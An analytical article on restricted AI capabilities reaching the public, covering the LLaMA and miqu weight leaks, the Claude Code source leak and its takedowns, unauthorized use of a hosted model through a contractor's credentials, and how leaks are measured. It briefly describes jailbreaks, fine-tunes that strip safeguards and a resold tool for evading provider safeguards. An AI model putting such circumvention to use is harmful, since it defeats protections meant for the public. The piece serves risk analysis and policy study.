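# What happens after a restricted AI capability becomes public

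## Kinds of leak and what can be measured

A restricted AI capability is something an AI system can do, or a way of getting it to do something, that only a chosen group can use, such as a company's staff, approved researchers or selected customers. Many such capabilities later reach the public. Sometimes the holder releases them or a researcher publishes them, and sometimes they leak, meaning they get out without the holder's consent.

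In February 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. The next month somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the link quickly spread across the internet, the news site CyberScoop reported. Board members were soon claiming to run the model on their own machines, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and Meta could not access those machines. A group that Microsoft sued in December 2024 had gained access to AI services, but the model itself never left the company servers. The group's members gathered customers' login credentials exposed on public websites, used them to enter the services, and resold the access. Steven Masada, a Microsoft lawyer, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft revoked the access when it found out.

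### Weights, and what people do to them

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs become useful. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and change it. The developer of a hosted model keeps that file on its own servers and lets users send requests. An open-weight model's file is available for anyone to download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their training data and code. It also distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source". Meta's later Llama models, for example, are downloadable, but they come without the training code and under a restrictive licence, which does little to stop someone willing to break it.

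Once a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer can no longer undo the release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model entirely. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing both models for every customer, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After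 Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown a day later.

People who have a model's weights mostly use them to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or to shrink it to run on cheaper hardware.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter needs much less. The model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers. A grid $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million of them. The adapter leaves $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, so the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ might be 4,096 by 8 and $A$ 8 by 4,096. Only the 65,536 numbers in $B$ and $A$ need training, about 0.4 per cent as many as in $W$, and the result is a small file that people can share separately from the model.

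Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At the common 16 bits, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits it takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold, though the model loses some quality. Quantizing DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, to 4 bits shrinks it to roughly 336 gigabytes, which still requires a server with several expensive processors. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion weights made up around three quarters of downloads.

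A jailbreak is an input, often just text, that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Using one doesn't require access to the model's weights. Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden help, from narrow ones, which unlock some of it in particular circumstances. The company suspects that no provider can currently prevent narrow jailbreaks.

### What a newcomer needs

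Four things can become public: a model's weights, a written method, an attack prompt and a ready-made tool. They require very different levels of skill to use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) grades technical skill in five tiers. The scale describes attackers, but it works well enough for grading the four by the skill each requires.

An attack prompt ranks lowest of the four kinds of leak. Zhang's "basic" actor types requests into someone else's interface, and using a copied jailbreak requires only that, an account and a phone. An attack prompt is also the easiest of the four for a user to lose, since the provider can train the model against it or filter it out.

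Using a model's weights takes second-tier skill in Zhang's scheme, which means being able to run a model on one's own machine and handle quantization. The hardware needed ranges from a laptop to a rack of processors, depending on the model's size. Changing the weights takes fourth-tier skill, but once one expert has done it and uploaded the result, everyone else needs only second-tier skill to use it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

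A written method is probably the hardest kind of leak to use. A paper may explain how to remove a safeguard or how to search for jailbreaks automatically, but the reader still has to turn it into working code, find the data and computing power, and work out why the first attempt failed. That puts most methods at the third or fourth tier. However, a method outlasts any one model, because readers can try it on the next.

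A tool packs all of that work into something a person installs or rents, so it reaches more people than a paper does. One person does the difficult part once, and the users never have to understand it. For example, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members of a group the company sued into creators, who wrote the software for getting round the safeguards, providers, who adapted it and supplied it at various levels of service and payment, and users, who made the images, often sexual ones of celebrities. Microsoft's diagram of the network shows only two creators. According to an email tip to the company's lawyers, one proxy service had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, but the proportion of users to creators is believable. Rented tools are easier to disrupt than weights. This one depended on stolen access to hosted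 models, and it was disrupted when Microsoft closed the accounts and seized a website.

A company that can cut off access may also not do so quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private forum had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. Mythos is a hosted model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Two days later Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg's reporting, said the group still had access. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) dated the first entry to 7 April and noted that Anthropic had accidentally exposed source code weeks before.

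| Date | What got out | Route | Could the holder withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–November 2019 | Weights of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model | Staged release, smallest version first | No |
| June 2019 | DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images | Sale by its maker | The maker took it offline; copies went on circulating |
| August 2022 | Weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model | Planned release | No |
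| March 2023 | Weights of LLaMA | Link on 4chan | No |
| July 2023 | A method for generating jailbreaks automatically, with code | Academic publication | Providers could block known prompts, not the method |
| January 2024 | Quantized weights of "miqu", a Mistral model | Upload by an employee of a customer | No |
| By December 2024 | Access to hosted AI services, and a tool for getting round their safeguards | Exposed customer credentials, then resale | Yes: Microsoft revoked the access |
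| August 2025 | Weights of gpt-oss-120b | Planned release | No |
| 2025 | HexStrike AI, software that lets language models operate hacking tools | Publication by its maker | Not once others had copies |
| Spring 2026 | Source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Accidental exposure | Not once others had copies |
| April 2026 | Use of Mythos, a hosted model | A contractor's access and a guessed location | In principle; the group reportedly still had access two weeks later |
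| June 2026 | A reported jailbreak of Fable 5, a hosted model | Disclosure to the US government | Anthropic switched off the model itself |

### Six measures and their blind spots

The time to the first public copy can be calculated from just two dates, but the second is the date on which somebody noticed the copy. Outsiders used Mythos for two weeks before the public heard of it, and a theft might never be recorded if the thief kept quiet. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because they also judge that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

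Downloads are the most quoted measure and perhaps the most misread. Most figures come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where a "download" is any request to the server that holds the model's files. Lambert and Brand note that the count is inflated by bots, automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same model, and repeated downloads by one user, especially for small models. The count can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and serve it to many customers, and copies shared by torrent or through other sites are not counted. Cleaning the data also requires judgement. Lambert and Brand put the total for their tracked models at over 3 billion in one place and at 2.04 billion in another, probably because the second figure rests partly on a series from which they had filtered unexplained spikes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used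 better data, Hugging Face's internal records with duplicates removed, but those records still measure downloads rather than use.

Lambert and Brand defend downloads as a rough guide, because the other usage data they have follow the same trends. For broad comparisons between countries that seems right. For a single model it can fail badly. Meta's Llama family had 476 million cumulative downloads by March 2026. Yet on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Meta's share of the text that open models processed had fallen from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later. (OpenRouter's figures cover only each month's ten most used open models, so "zero" means that Llama had dropped off the list.)

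The number of modified versions is better evidence that outsiders did something with a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, ranks models by how many modified versions, or "children", they have. Such counts rely on labels that name the parent model, and they miss every version that its maker did not publish. They can also include spam. Lambert and Brand attribute most of a spike in June 2024 to it, even though they counted only versions with more than five downloads. They also leave out copies that repackage a model for home computers. This makes sense for measuring innovation, but it understates reach, since a newcomer with a laptop will usually want exactly that kind of copy. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) also looks for models inside Spaces, the small public applications that Hugging Face hosts, though this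 catches only applications that people choose to make public.

One measure of a leak is how much money, hardware and time it takes to use the capability. Zhang's scale has budgets from under $1,000 to over $10 million and times from under a day to more than six months. A price means little without a date, because it goes out of date quickly as quantization improves and hardware gets cheaper. It also leaves out the skill required and doesn't apply to users who don't pay. The defendants in Microsoft's case, for example, used customers' accounts without their knowledge.

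Recorded misuse is the measure most people want, but it is also the one that depends most on where investigators look. Bengio and colleagues find that individual cases of AI-made scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but systematic data on how common or severe they are remain limited. The provider of a hosted model can read its logs, and Anthropic made customers of Fable 5 accept 30 days of data retention partly so that it could study jailbreaks. Someone running an open-weight model at home leaves no log with anyone, so investigators mostly learn of misuse when its product appears, as with images that circulate or malware that an analyst takes apart. A simple tally will therefore tend to make hosted models look worse than they are compared with open-weight ones.

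Time to defence is the time between a capability becoming public and a patch, block or revocation. This measure works tolerably well for hosted models. For open weights there may be no end date, because the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it. An announced fix may also not work, so the useful end date is when testing shows that the attack no longer succeeds.

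### Why "after" does not mean "because of"

If reports of some kind of AI-assisted fraud triple in the year after a model leaks, the leak is one of several possible explanations. Cumulative downloads of the models that Lambert and Brand tracked grew sixfold between March 2025 and March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion. In a year like that, we would expect more of nearly everything people do with open models, including fraud. Investigators may also have started looking for the fraud because the leak was in the news, and some fraudsters may have switched software without committing more fraud.

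The most useful quantity to measure is marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing means. Anthropic made an argument about marginal risk when it protested the June 2026 order. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the reported jailbreak and said that it turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was assessing the right quantity. Marginal risk also depends on whose abilities serve as the baseline. Zhang points out that two laboratories with different attackers in mind can seem to measure the same risk while using different baselines, because a model that adds nothing for an expert may add a good deal for a beginner. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each acceptable compared with the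 one before, can add up to a large increase in risk.

Some evidence is stronger than a rising trend in harm. Investigators sometimes find the released file or tool in a criminal's possession, or a harm jumps within days of a release while similar harms that the release could not have affected stay flat. But even a recovered file proves only that the criminal used it. The same person might have managed with something else, depending on what was available and how soon an equivalent would have become public anyway.

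## How restricted systems get out, and why copies cannot be recalled

### An approved recipient passes the file on

In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a language model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral offered only as a hosted service. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an older model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mensch suggested on the upload's page that the uploader might credit Mistral, but did not publicly demand the model's removal.

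A watermark can help a company identify whose copy leaked, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the file. Quantization also did little to stop outsiders from modifying the model. They soon converted the weights back to a 16-bit format and blended the result with other models. The conversion doesn't restore the lost precision, but it lets ordinary fine-tuning tools read the weights.

Stable Diffusion XL 0.9, an image model, leaked in a similar way in the summer of 2023. Its developer, Stability AI, gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a research-only licence. By early July, people who had never applied were sharing the files. Stability AI released the finished version 1.0 to everyone on 26 July, so the leak gave outsiders access to the model only about three weeks early.

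Approved recipients of LLaMA, Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 and miqu all held the complete file, and little besides a licence or contract kept them from uploading it. Such an agreement binds the people who accept it much more than it binds a stranger who gets the file from somebody else. An intruder can also steal a file the owner never shared, as happened in October 2022 to NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures.

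### The owner publishes it by mistake

Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer. It sends requests to Anthropic's hosted models and acts on the replies, for example by editing files or running commands. Developers call this kind of software a harness. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that at least some of the product's abilities come from the harness rather than the model.

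Anthropic distributes the program through npm, a public registry of software packages, in a compressed form that people find hard to read. Developers trace faults with a source map, a file that links the compressed code to the readable original. According to Zscaler, a security company, the leak happened because Bun, the software that built the package, produces a source map by default, and nobody had excluded such files from the package. Version 2.1.88, which Anthropic published on 31 March 2026, included a 59.8-megabyte map. The map contained the address of a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Anyone could download the archive, which held about 513,000 lines of readable code in 1,906 files.

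Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said that staff had made a mistake in one of a few manual steps in the release process, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in February 2025, and only days before the 2026 leak Anthropic had left close to 3,000 internal files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos, Nolan reported. Better protection for the model weights would not have prevented any of these leaks, since no attacker was involved.

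Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found the map and announced it on X, in a post that drew more than 28.8 million views, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic withdrew the faulty package, but by then people had copied the archive to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the first copies appeared within hours of the discovery.

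The archive contained no model weights, no user data and, according to Zscaler, none of Anthropic's safety pipelines. Anyone using the code still had to connect it to a model. Outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak, so Axios considered the product roadmap the main news. The code contained dozens of features that looked finished but had not shipped, such as an assistant that keeps working while its user is away.

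One part of the code did lose value once outsiders could read it. Anthropic had included a defence against distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's outputs. According to The Hacker News, the program inserted fake tool definitions into its requests so that anyone collecting the traffic as training data would also collect the fakes. A competitor who knows about them can try to filter them out.

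### How many takedowns, and how many stood

Anthropic responded under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that protects a website from liability for its users' copying if it promptly removes what a copyright holder complains about. No judge examines the complaint first. GitHub stores code in project folders called repositories, and anyone can make a linked personal copy of one, called a fork. GitHub used to disable all the forks along with the original. In 2014 it began requiring complainants to investigate and name each fork, because forks can differ greatly from the original, as GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explained.

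There is an exception for large networks. The leaked copy's fork network had more than 100 repositories, and Anthropic asserted that most of them infringed to the same extent as the original. PiunikaWeb reported that GitHub then disabled the entire network of over 8,100 repositories. Many of these contained nothing from the leak. Developers who had forked Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which contains examples and documentation, also received notices. One of them had edited only a single instruction file. Cherny said that this was unintentional and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it.

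Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub could restore the others, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). That left 97 takedowns in place, about 1.2 per cent of the first sweep. People often cite 8,100 as the number of notices, as that title does, but it is almost certainly the number of repositories. Jenkins reports that GitHub processed 2,661 notices in all of 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories. If Anthropic had sent 8,100 notices, it would have sent three times that year's total in a day or so.

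Anthropic had already tried this on a smaller scale. After the February 2025 leak, it asked GitHub to take down a repository that it said contained its original work. A notice that GitHub (2025) processed that March covered a network of 15 repositories.

The 2026 sweep left many copies online. The Hacker News described a still-available public copy with more than 82,000 forks. A repository with that many forks can't have belonged to a network of 8,100, so the most popular copy seems to have been outside the first sweep. Zscaler, writing after Anthropic had sent some of its notices, still found the code in hundreds of public repositories.

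### The rewrite

While Anthropic's lawyers were dealing with copies, Sigrid Jin, a developer in Korea, used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code from TypeScript into Python, and published the result overnight as Claw-Code. The rewrite might not legally be a copy. Jenkins reports that it collected about 100,000 bookmarks and became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. The project's maintainers describe the repository as "now" centred on the Python version rather than on the exposed TypeScript, which suggests that it once held the leaked code.

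It is unclear whether Anthropic could have Claw-Code removed. Companies that want to imitate a program lawfully have traditionally separated the engineers who study the original from those who write the new version. Jin's method had no such separation, and Jenkins thinks the rewrite probably counts as a derivative work, which would normally need permission. But Anthropic may have trouble proving that it owns the original. Claude reportedly wrote around 90 per cent of Claude Code, and the US Copyright Office refuses protection where a machine rather than a person determined the expressive elements. No court has ruled on either point. Claw-Code was still online on 30 April, a month after the leak, and heise online's *Claude Code Leak* also describes it as surviving the takedowns.

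In earlier decades, a team would have needed many months to translate half a million lines of code into another language, giving the owner time to try to stop them. Jin rewrote only the core, but finished in one night. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* concluded that leaked code now spreads faster than anyone can contain it.

### Fake copies and stolen passwords

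The clearest harm came from the publicity rather than the code. The GitHub user idbzoomh posted a repository, claiming it held the leaked source, rebuilt with "unlocked" business features and no message limits. It appeared near the top of Google's results for searches such as "leaked Claude Code". The download installed Vidar, which steals saved passwords, session tokens and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. Zscaler found and analysed the download, and Help Net Security's *Claude Code source code leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) publicised the warning.

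The number of victims is uncertain. Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026) counted 533 downloads of the current file by 7 April. Total downloads were higher, because the operators had replaced two earlier files whose counts are gone. There could still be fewer than 533 victims, because some of the downloaders were presumably security researchers and others may never have opened the file.

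It is also unclear how much of this harm the leak caused. The same operators had probably been running the scheme since February under the names of more than 25 other products, according to TrendAI's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, from Trend Micro's research team. They switched to Claude Code's name within 24 hours of the leak because many people were searching for it. Without the leak they would have kept using other names, and some of the same people might have downloaded those versions instead. The leak therefore added only the harm to the extra victims this lure attracted, and nobody has estimated how many there were. TrendAI's scan of GitHub suggests a limit to how large the problem was there. It found 104 repositories with related names created within a week of the leak, and confirmed two as malicious.

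Two other reports from that week show how easily people can blame a leak for too much. Somebody registered five npm package names that matched internal components of Claude Code, and a researcher warned that attackers were preparing to target anyone who tried to build the leaked source. The Hacker News later added that Anthropic appeared to have reserved the names to keep attackers from using them. Some people who installed or updated Claude Code on 31 March may also have received a program that gave attackers remote control of their machines. The program came from a separate attack on a widely used software library, and the attackers had published their malicious versions of it early that morning, before the leak became news.

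More serious harm may have followed later. Zscaler warned that attackers who could read the code would find it easier to exploit known flaws in Claude Code and discover new ones. The warning is plausible, but the password thieves' campaign is not evidence for it, because they didn't need the code.

### Outsiders find a way into a hosted system

The people who used Mythos without permission in April 2026 never had a copy of the model. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, and one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group combined that member's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI. The Mercor material indicated how Anthropic had named or placed things in the past, and the group used it to guess the model's web address. *Unauthorized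 Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, described the techniques as ordinary and well known.

Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, reckoned that this probably meant thousands of people, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes Lindner as saying that every addition to the group made it more likely. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose that each of 1,000 people has a 0.1 per cent chance of letting access slip in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least one of them does so is

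$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

With 5,000 people it exceeds 99 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate per person, but even a very low one adds up quickly.

Most of what is known about the group's use of Mythos comes from one anonymous person, who spoke to Bloomberg and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group had access, but much weaker evidence of how it used that access over two weeks. The person, who would have a strong reason to describe the use as harmless, said that the members used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's summary, they had it build simple websites, for example, and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

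Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. It did not say whether it had cut the group off. VKTR noted that the company had also not confirmed how the group got in or whether its members had used any of the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic appears not to have published fuller findings since, so how and when the access ended remains unknown.

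Lindner went further and argued that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That is a reasonable judgement about how weak the barrier was, but it isn't evidence that anyone else used the model. A state that had used it would have had good reason not to reveal its access to a reporter.

Anthropic or the contractor could withdraw access to Mythos because it was a hosted model. They could cancel the credentials, move the model to a new address, require a second proof of identity or switch the model off, and any one of these would end the group's use by that route. Server logs, if there were any, would also be far better evidence of what the group had asked for than the group's own description.

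Even here, withdrawing access stops future requests but cannot recall answers that users have already saved. For a model whose main danger is finding software flaws, the saved answers could matter more than continued access, because a description of a flaw remains useful until somebody fixes the flaw. The owner also has to notice the unauthorized access before withdrawing it, which is harder when intruders use a contractor's account. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* pointed to the risk of relying on vendors' environments instead of technical controls to restrict access, and IANS urged closer scrutiny of AI vendors.

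### Why a takedown cannot catch every copy

A takedown notice is a request for one host to remove material at particular addresses. It works well when the host cooperates and has the only copy. Once people have downloaded a file, each of them has a complete copy on a private disk, where no notice will reach it, and any of them can upload it again.

Some people who have a copy will upload it to other hosts. The owner then has to find each copy, work out who runs the site and send a separate complaint, perhaps under another country's law. Some hosting platforms have no operator who could comply. A personal blog post, wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, mentions copies of Claude Code on decentralized platforms that don't respond to takedown notices. The blog is a weak source, but such platforms do exist, and putting a file on one takes little skill.

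Others will change the name, which takes little effort. After GitHub blocked the account idbzoomh, the operators behind the fake copies continued as idbzoomh1 with the same malware. According to TrendAI, when GitHub removes a repository, they routinely open a new account and choose a new product to imitate.

A host could try to recognise the file instead of its name. The usual method is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on every byte of the file, and block uploads with the same hash. But changing one byte produces a completely different hash. Quantizing a model, or converting it to another format as people did with miqu, changes nearly every byte while the model behaves almost as before. To catch these versions, the host would have to compare each upload's weights or behaviour with the leaked model's, which takes far more work than comparing hashes.

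Peer-to-peer sharing needs no central host. BitTorrent, the best-known system, splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece can pass it on to others. A newcomer needs only a short line of text that identifies the file, so deleting the web page where that line first appeared doesn't affect the copies. LLaMA spread this way. A torrent stops working when the people online no longer have every piece between them, which can happen if people lose interest, but an owner has no practical way to cause this.

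Derivatives are the hardest to trace. If someone fine-tunes a leaked model, merges it with other models and publishes the result under a new name without mentioning its origin, Hugging Face's labels show no link to the leak. A software rewrite such as Claw-Code may share no line of text with the original.

Even a very efficient owner is unlikely to remove every copy. If each takedown succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the copies are independent, an owner facing 100 copies has about a 37 per cent chance of removing them all. With 1,000 copies, the chance is about 0.004 per cent. These figures overstate the owner's chances, because they assume the owner knows about every copy and nobody makes new ones in the meantime.

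### Whether removal still reduces casual use

Takedowns can still be useful. Most curious people will look in one or two places and give up if they find a dead link, and PiunikaWeb observed that the directly leaked files became harder to find after the sweep. A takedown also shows companies that the owner is prepared to enforce its rights, and a competitor with lawyers will usually tell its engineers to stay away from the files. Meanwhile, the leaked copy loses value by the week because the product changes so often. Anthropic had already moved on to version 2.1.89.

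However, a real test would need counts of how many people downloaded Claude Code's source before and after the removals, and there are none. Bookmarks and forks measure interest, and they suggest the opposite. The copy with 82,000 forks stayed up through the first days, and Claw-Code attracted even more bookmarks than that copy had. Removing genuine copies may also have sent some people looking for the code to the fake one, but this is only a guess, because the fake repository appeared on the day of the leak and would have drawn visitors anyway.

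Removal probably reduces casual use when the owner acts quickly and nothing similar is available. The Claude Code leak met neither condition, because copies were up within hours and a free substitute followed overnight. Mistral and Stability AI arguably handled their leaks more sensibly. Mistral let its old model stay public, and Stability AI soon released a better version that made the leaked one obsolete. That response suits a company whose main worry is commercial, but when the leaked capability is dangerous, releasing a better version would make matters worse.

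Taking down a dangerous tool has the least effect on determined and skilled people, who know where else to look and may have saved a copy in the first hour. Most of the people who give up would have done no harm, but some would have. An impulsive teenager who wants a tool to humiliate a classmate may well stop at a dead link. That alone makes a takedown notice worth sending if it takes only an afternoon, provided the owner doesn't then treat the capability as contained.

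## What outsiders built from leaked weights

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 for approved researchers only, and by 3 March the weights were on a public torrent. The model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's paper, the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. Within ten days of the leak, hobbyists had LLaMA running on a phone and a university group had trained a version to follow instructions.

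### From torrent to phone

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, began downloading the torrent and found it would take more than 16 hours. One of the files that had already arrived contained the download link Meta had sent to the approved recipient, who had apparently included it by accident. Presser publicized the link, which fetched the weights directly from Meta, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the weights to a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads, and announced the new address in a post that drew more than 140,000 views.

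The first improvement required no training. Early users had mostly decided that LLaMA was bad, but Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the surrounding program picks one partly at random. Presser thought Meta's defaults made the choice too random and did nothing to stop the model repeating itself. With less randomness and a penalty for repetition, the output seemed close to GPT-3's. This is one enthusiast's impression, but it is a reason to distrust the first public judgments of a leaked model, since early users may be running it with poor settings.

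On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary MacBook. The programmer Simon Willison got the 7-billion-parameter version working on a laptop that night, and described doing so in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023). The next day somebody ran LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at about 10 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word). On 12 March another developer released a tool that installed and ran the model with two short commands. By 13 March LLaMA was running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, according to *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023).

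At first, these systems were too slow to be practical. An answer of 100 words is roughly 130 tokens, so it would have taken 22 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and nearly an hour on the phone. But in early May an unnamed Google researcher put the speed on a Pixel 6 at five tokens per second, in an internal memo that Patel and Ahmad (2023) published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. At that speed, the same answer would take 26 seconds.

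### How quantization made the model fit

LLaMA's developers stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. For the largest version,

$$65 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 130 \text{ GB}, \qquad 65 \times 10^9 \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 32.5 \text{ GB}.$$

At 16 bits the model needs at least two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Willison said these cost $8,000 or more apiece. At 4 bits it fits on one of them, or in the memory of an expensive laptop.

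Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the program divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. Suppose the largest weight in a block of 32 is 0.14. The program can use a step size of 0.02 and record every weight as a whole number of steps between −8 and 7. A weight of 0.113 becomes 6 steps, which the program reads back as 0.12. For weights within the range, the error is at most half a step, or 0.01 here. Errors of this size across billions of weights partly cancel out, so the model still works.

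The 32.5 gigabytes above is a minimum, because the scales take up space too. If each block of 32 weights has a 32-bit scale, that adds one bit per weight, making five in all. The smallest LLaMA takes up 13.48 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it has about 6.7 billion weights. At five bits each, they take up 4.2 gigabytes, close to the 4 gigabytes Willison reported for the quantized file.

Quantization also makes a model faster. To produce one token, the computer has to read nearly every weight from memory, and on a home machine this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes per second can produce at most 7 tokens per second with the 13.48-gigabyte file, but 25 with the 4-gigabyte one. The Raspberry Pi was so slow because even the small file didn't fit in its memory alongside everything else, and it had to keep fetching weights from storage.

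### How LoRA made retraining cheap

LLaMA could only continue text. Someone who wanted an explanation of relativity had to type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish the sentence. Companies deal with this by fine-tuning a model on example instructions and good responses, which people used to write by hand at considerable expense.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Stanford group avoided most of that expense. The group used text-davinci-003, a hosted OpenAI model, to generate 52,000 examples in the style of 175 hand-written ones, for under $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on these took three hours on eight data-centre processors and cost less than $100. Five students from the group compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca in 90 cases and the OpenAI model in 89. The group published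 the examples and the recipe on 13 March but asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. They later took down their public demonstration, citing its cost and inadequate content filters.

Eight such processors were still too many for most hobbyists. Within days, the developer Eric Wang adapted the recipe to use LoRA, which let him train the model within hours on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card made for video games.

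An adapter trains two thin grids of numbers for each grid of weights that it changes, and its rank is the width of those thin grids. At rank 8, it trains 65,536 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, 1/256 as many as the grid contains.

Most of the saving is in memory. For every number it adjusts, the training program also stores which way to move it and a running record of earlier moves. In a common setup this takes about 16 bytes per number, or about 108 gigabytes to adjust all 6.7 billion weights. The smallest LLaMA has 32 layers, so an adapter on two grids in each layer contains 64 × 65,536, or 4.2 million, trainable numbers, which need only 67 megabytes. The frozen weights still take up 13.5 of the card's 24 gigabytes. The finished adapter is a file of about 8 megabytes, small enough to email.

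A low rank limits what the adapter can change, because it can adjust each grid along only eight directions. People can ease this limit by adding adapters together, since two adapters of rank 8 can make a change of rank 16. The Google memo emphasized that one person could teach the model to follow instructions and someone else could then add dialogue without starting again.

On 17 March Willison noted (*80 posts tagged “llama”*) that the company Replicate had spent 90 minutes fine-tuning LLaMA on 60,000 lines from *The Simpsons*, and that the model could now produce passable dialogue for any of the characters.

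### Whether the imitators caught up

The best-known descendant of LLaMA was Vicuna, which a group of university researchers announced on 30 March. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, for around $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) put the model's quality at more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's, with GPT-4 as the judge. That figure was repeated more widely than the footnote that described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

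The Google memo described the best small open models as "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". The memo isn't very careful, and wrongly dates Vicuna to 19 March, for instance. Patel and Ahmad said that they disagreed with it, but many people in the industry believed something similar that spring.

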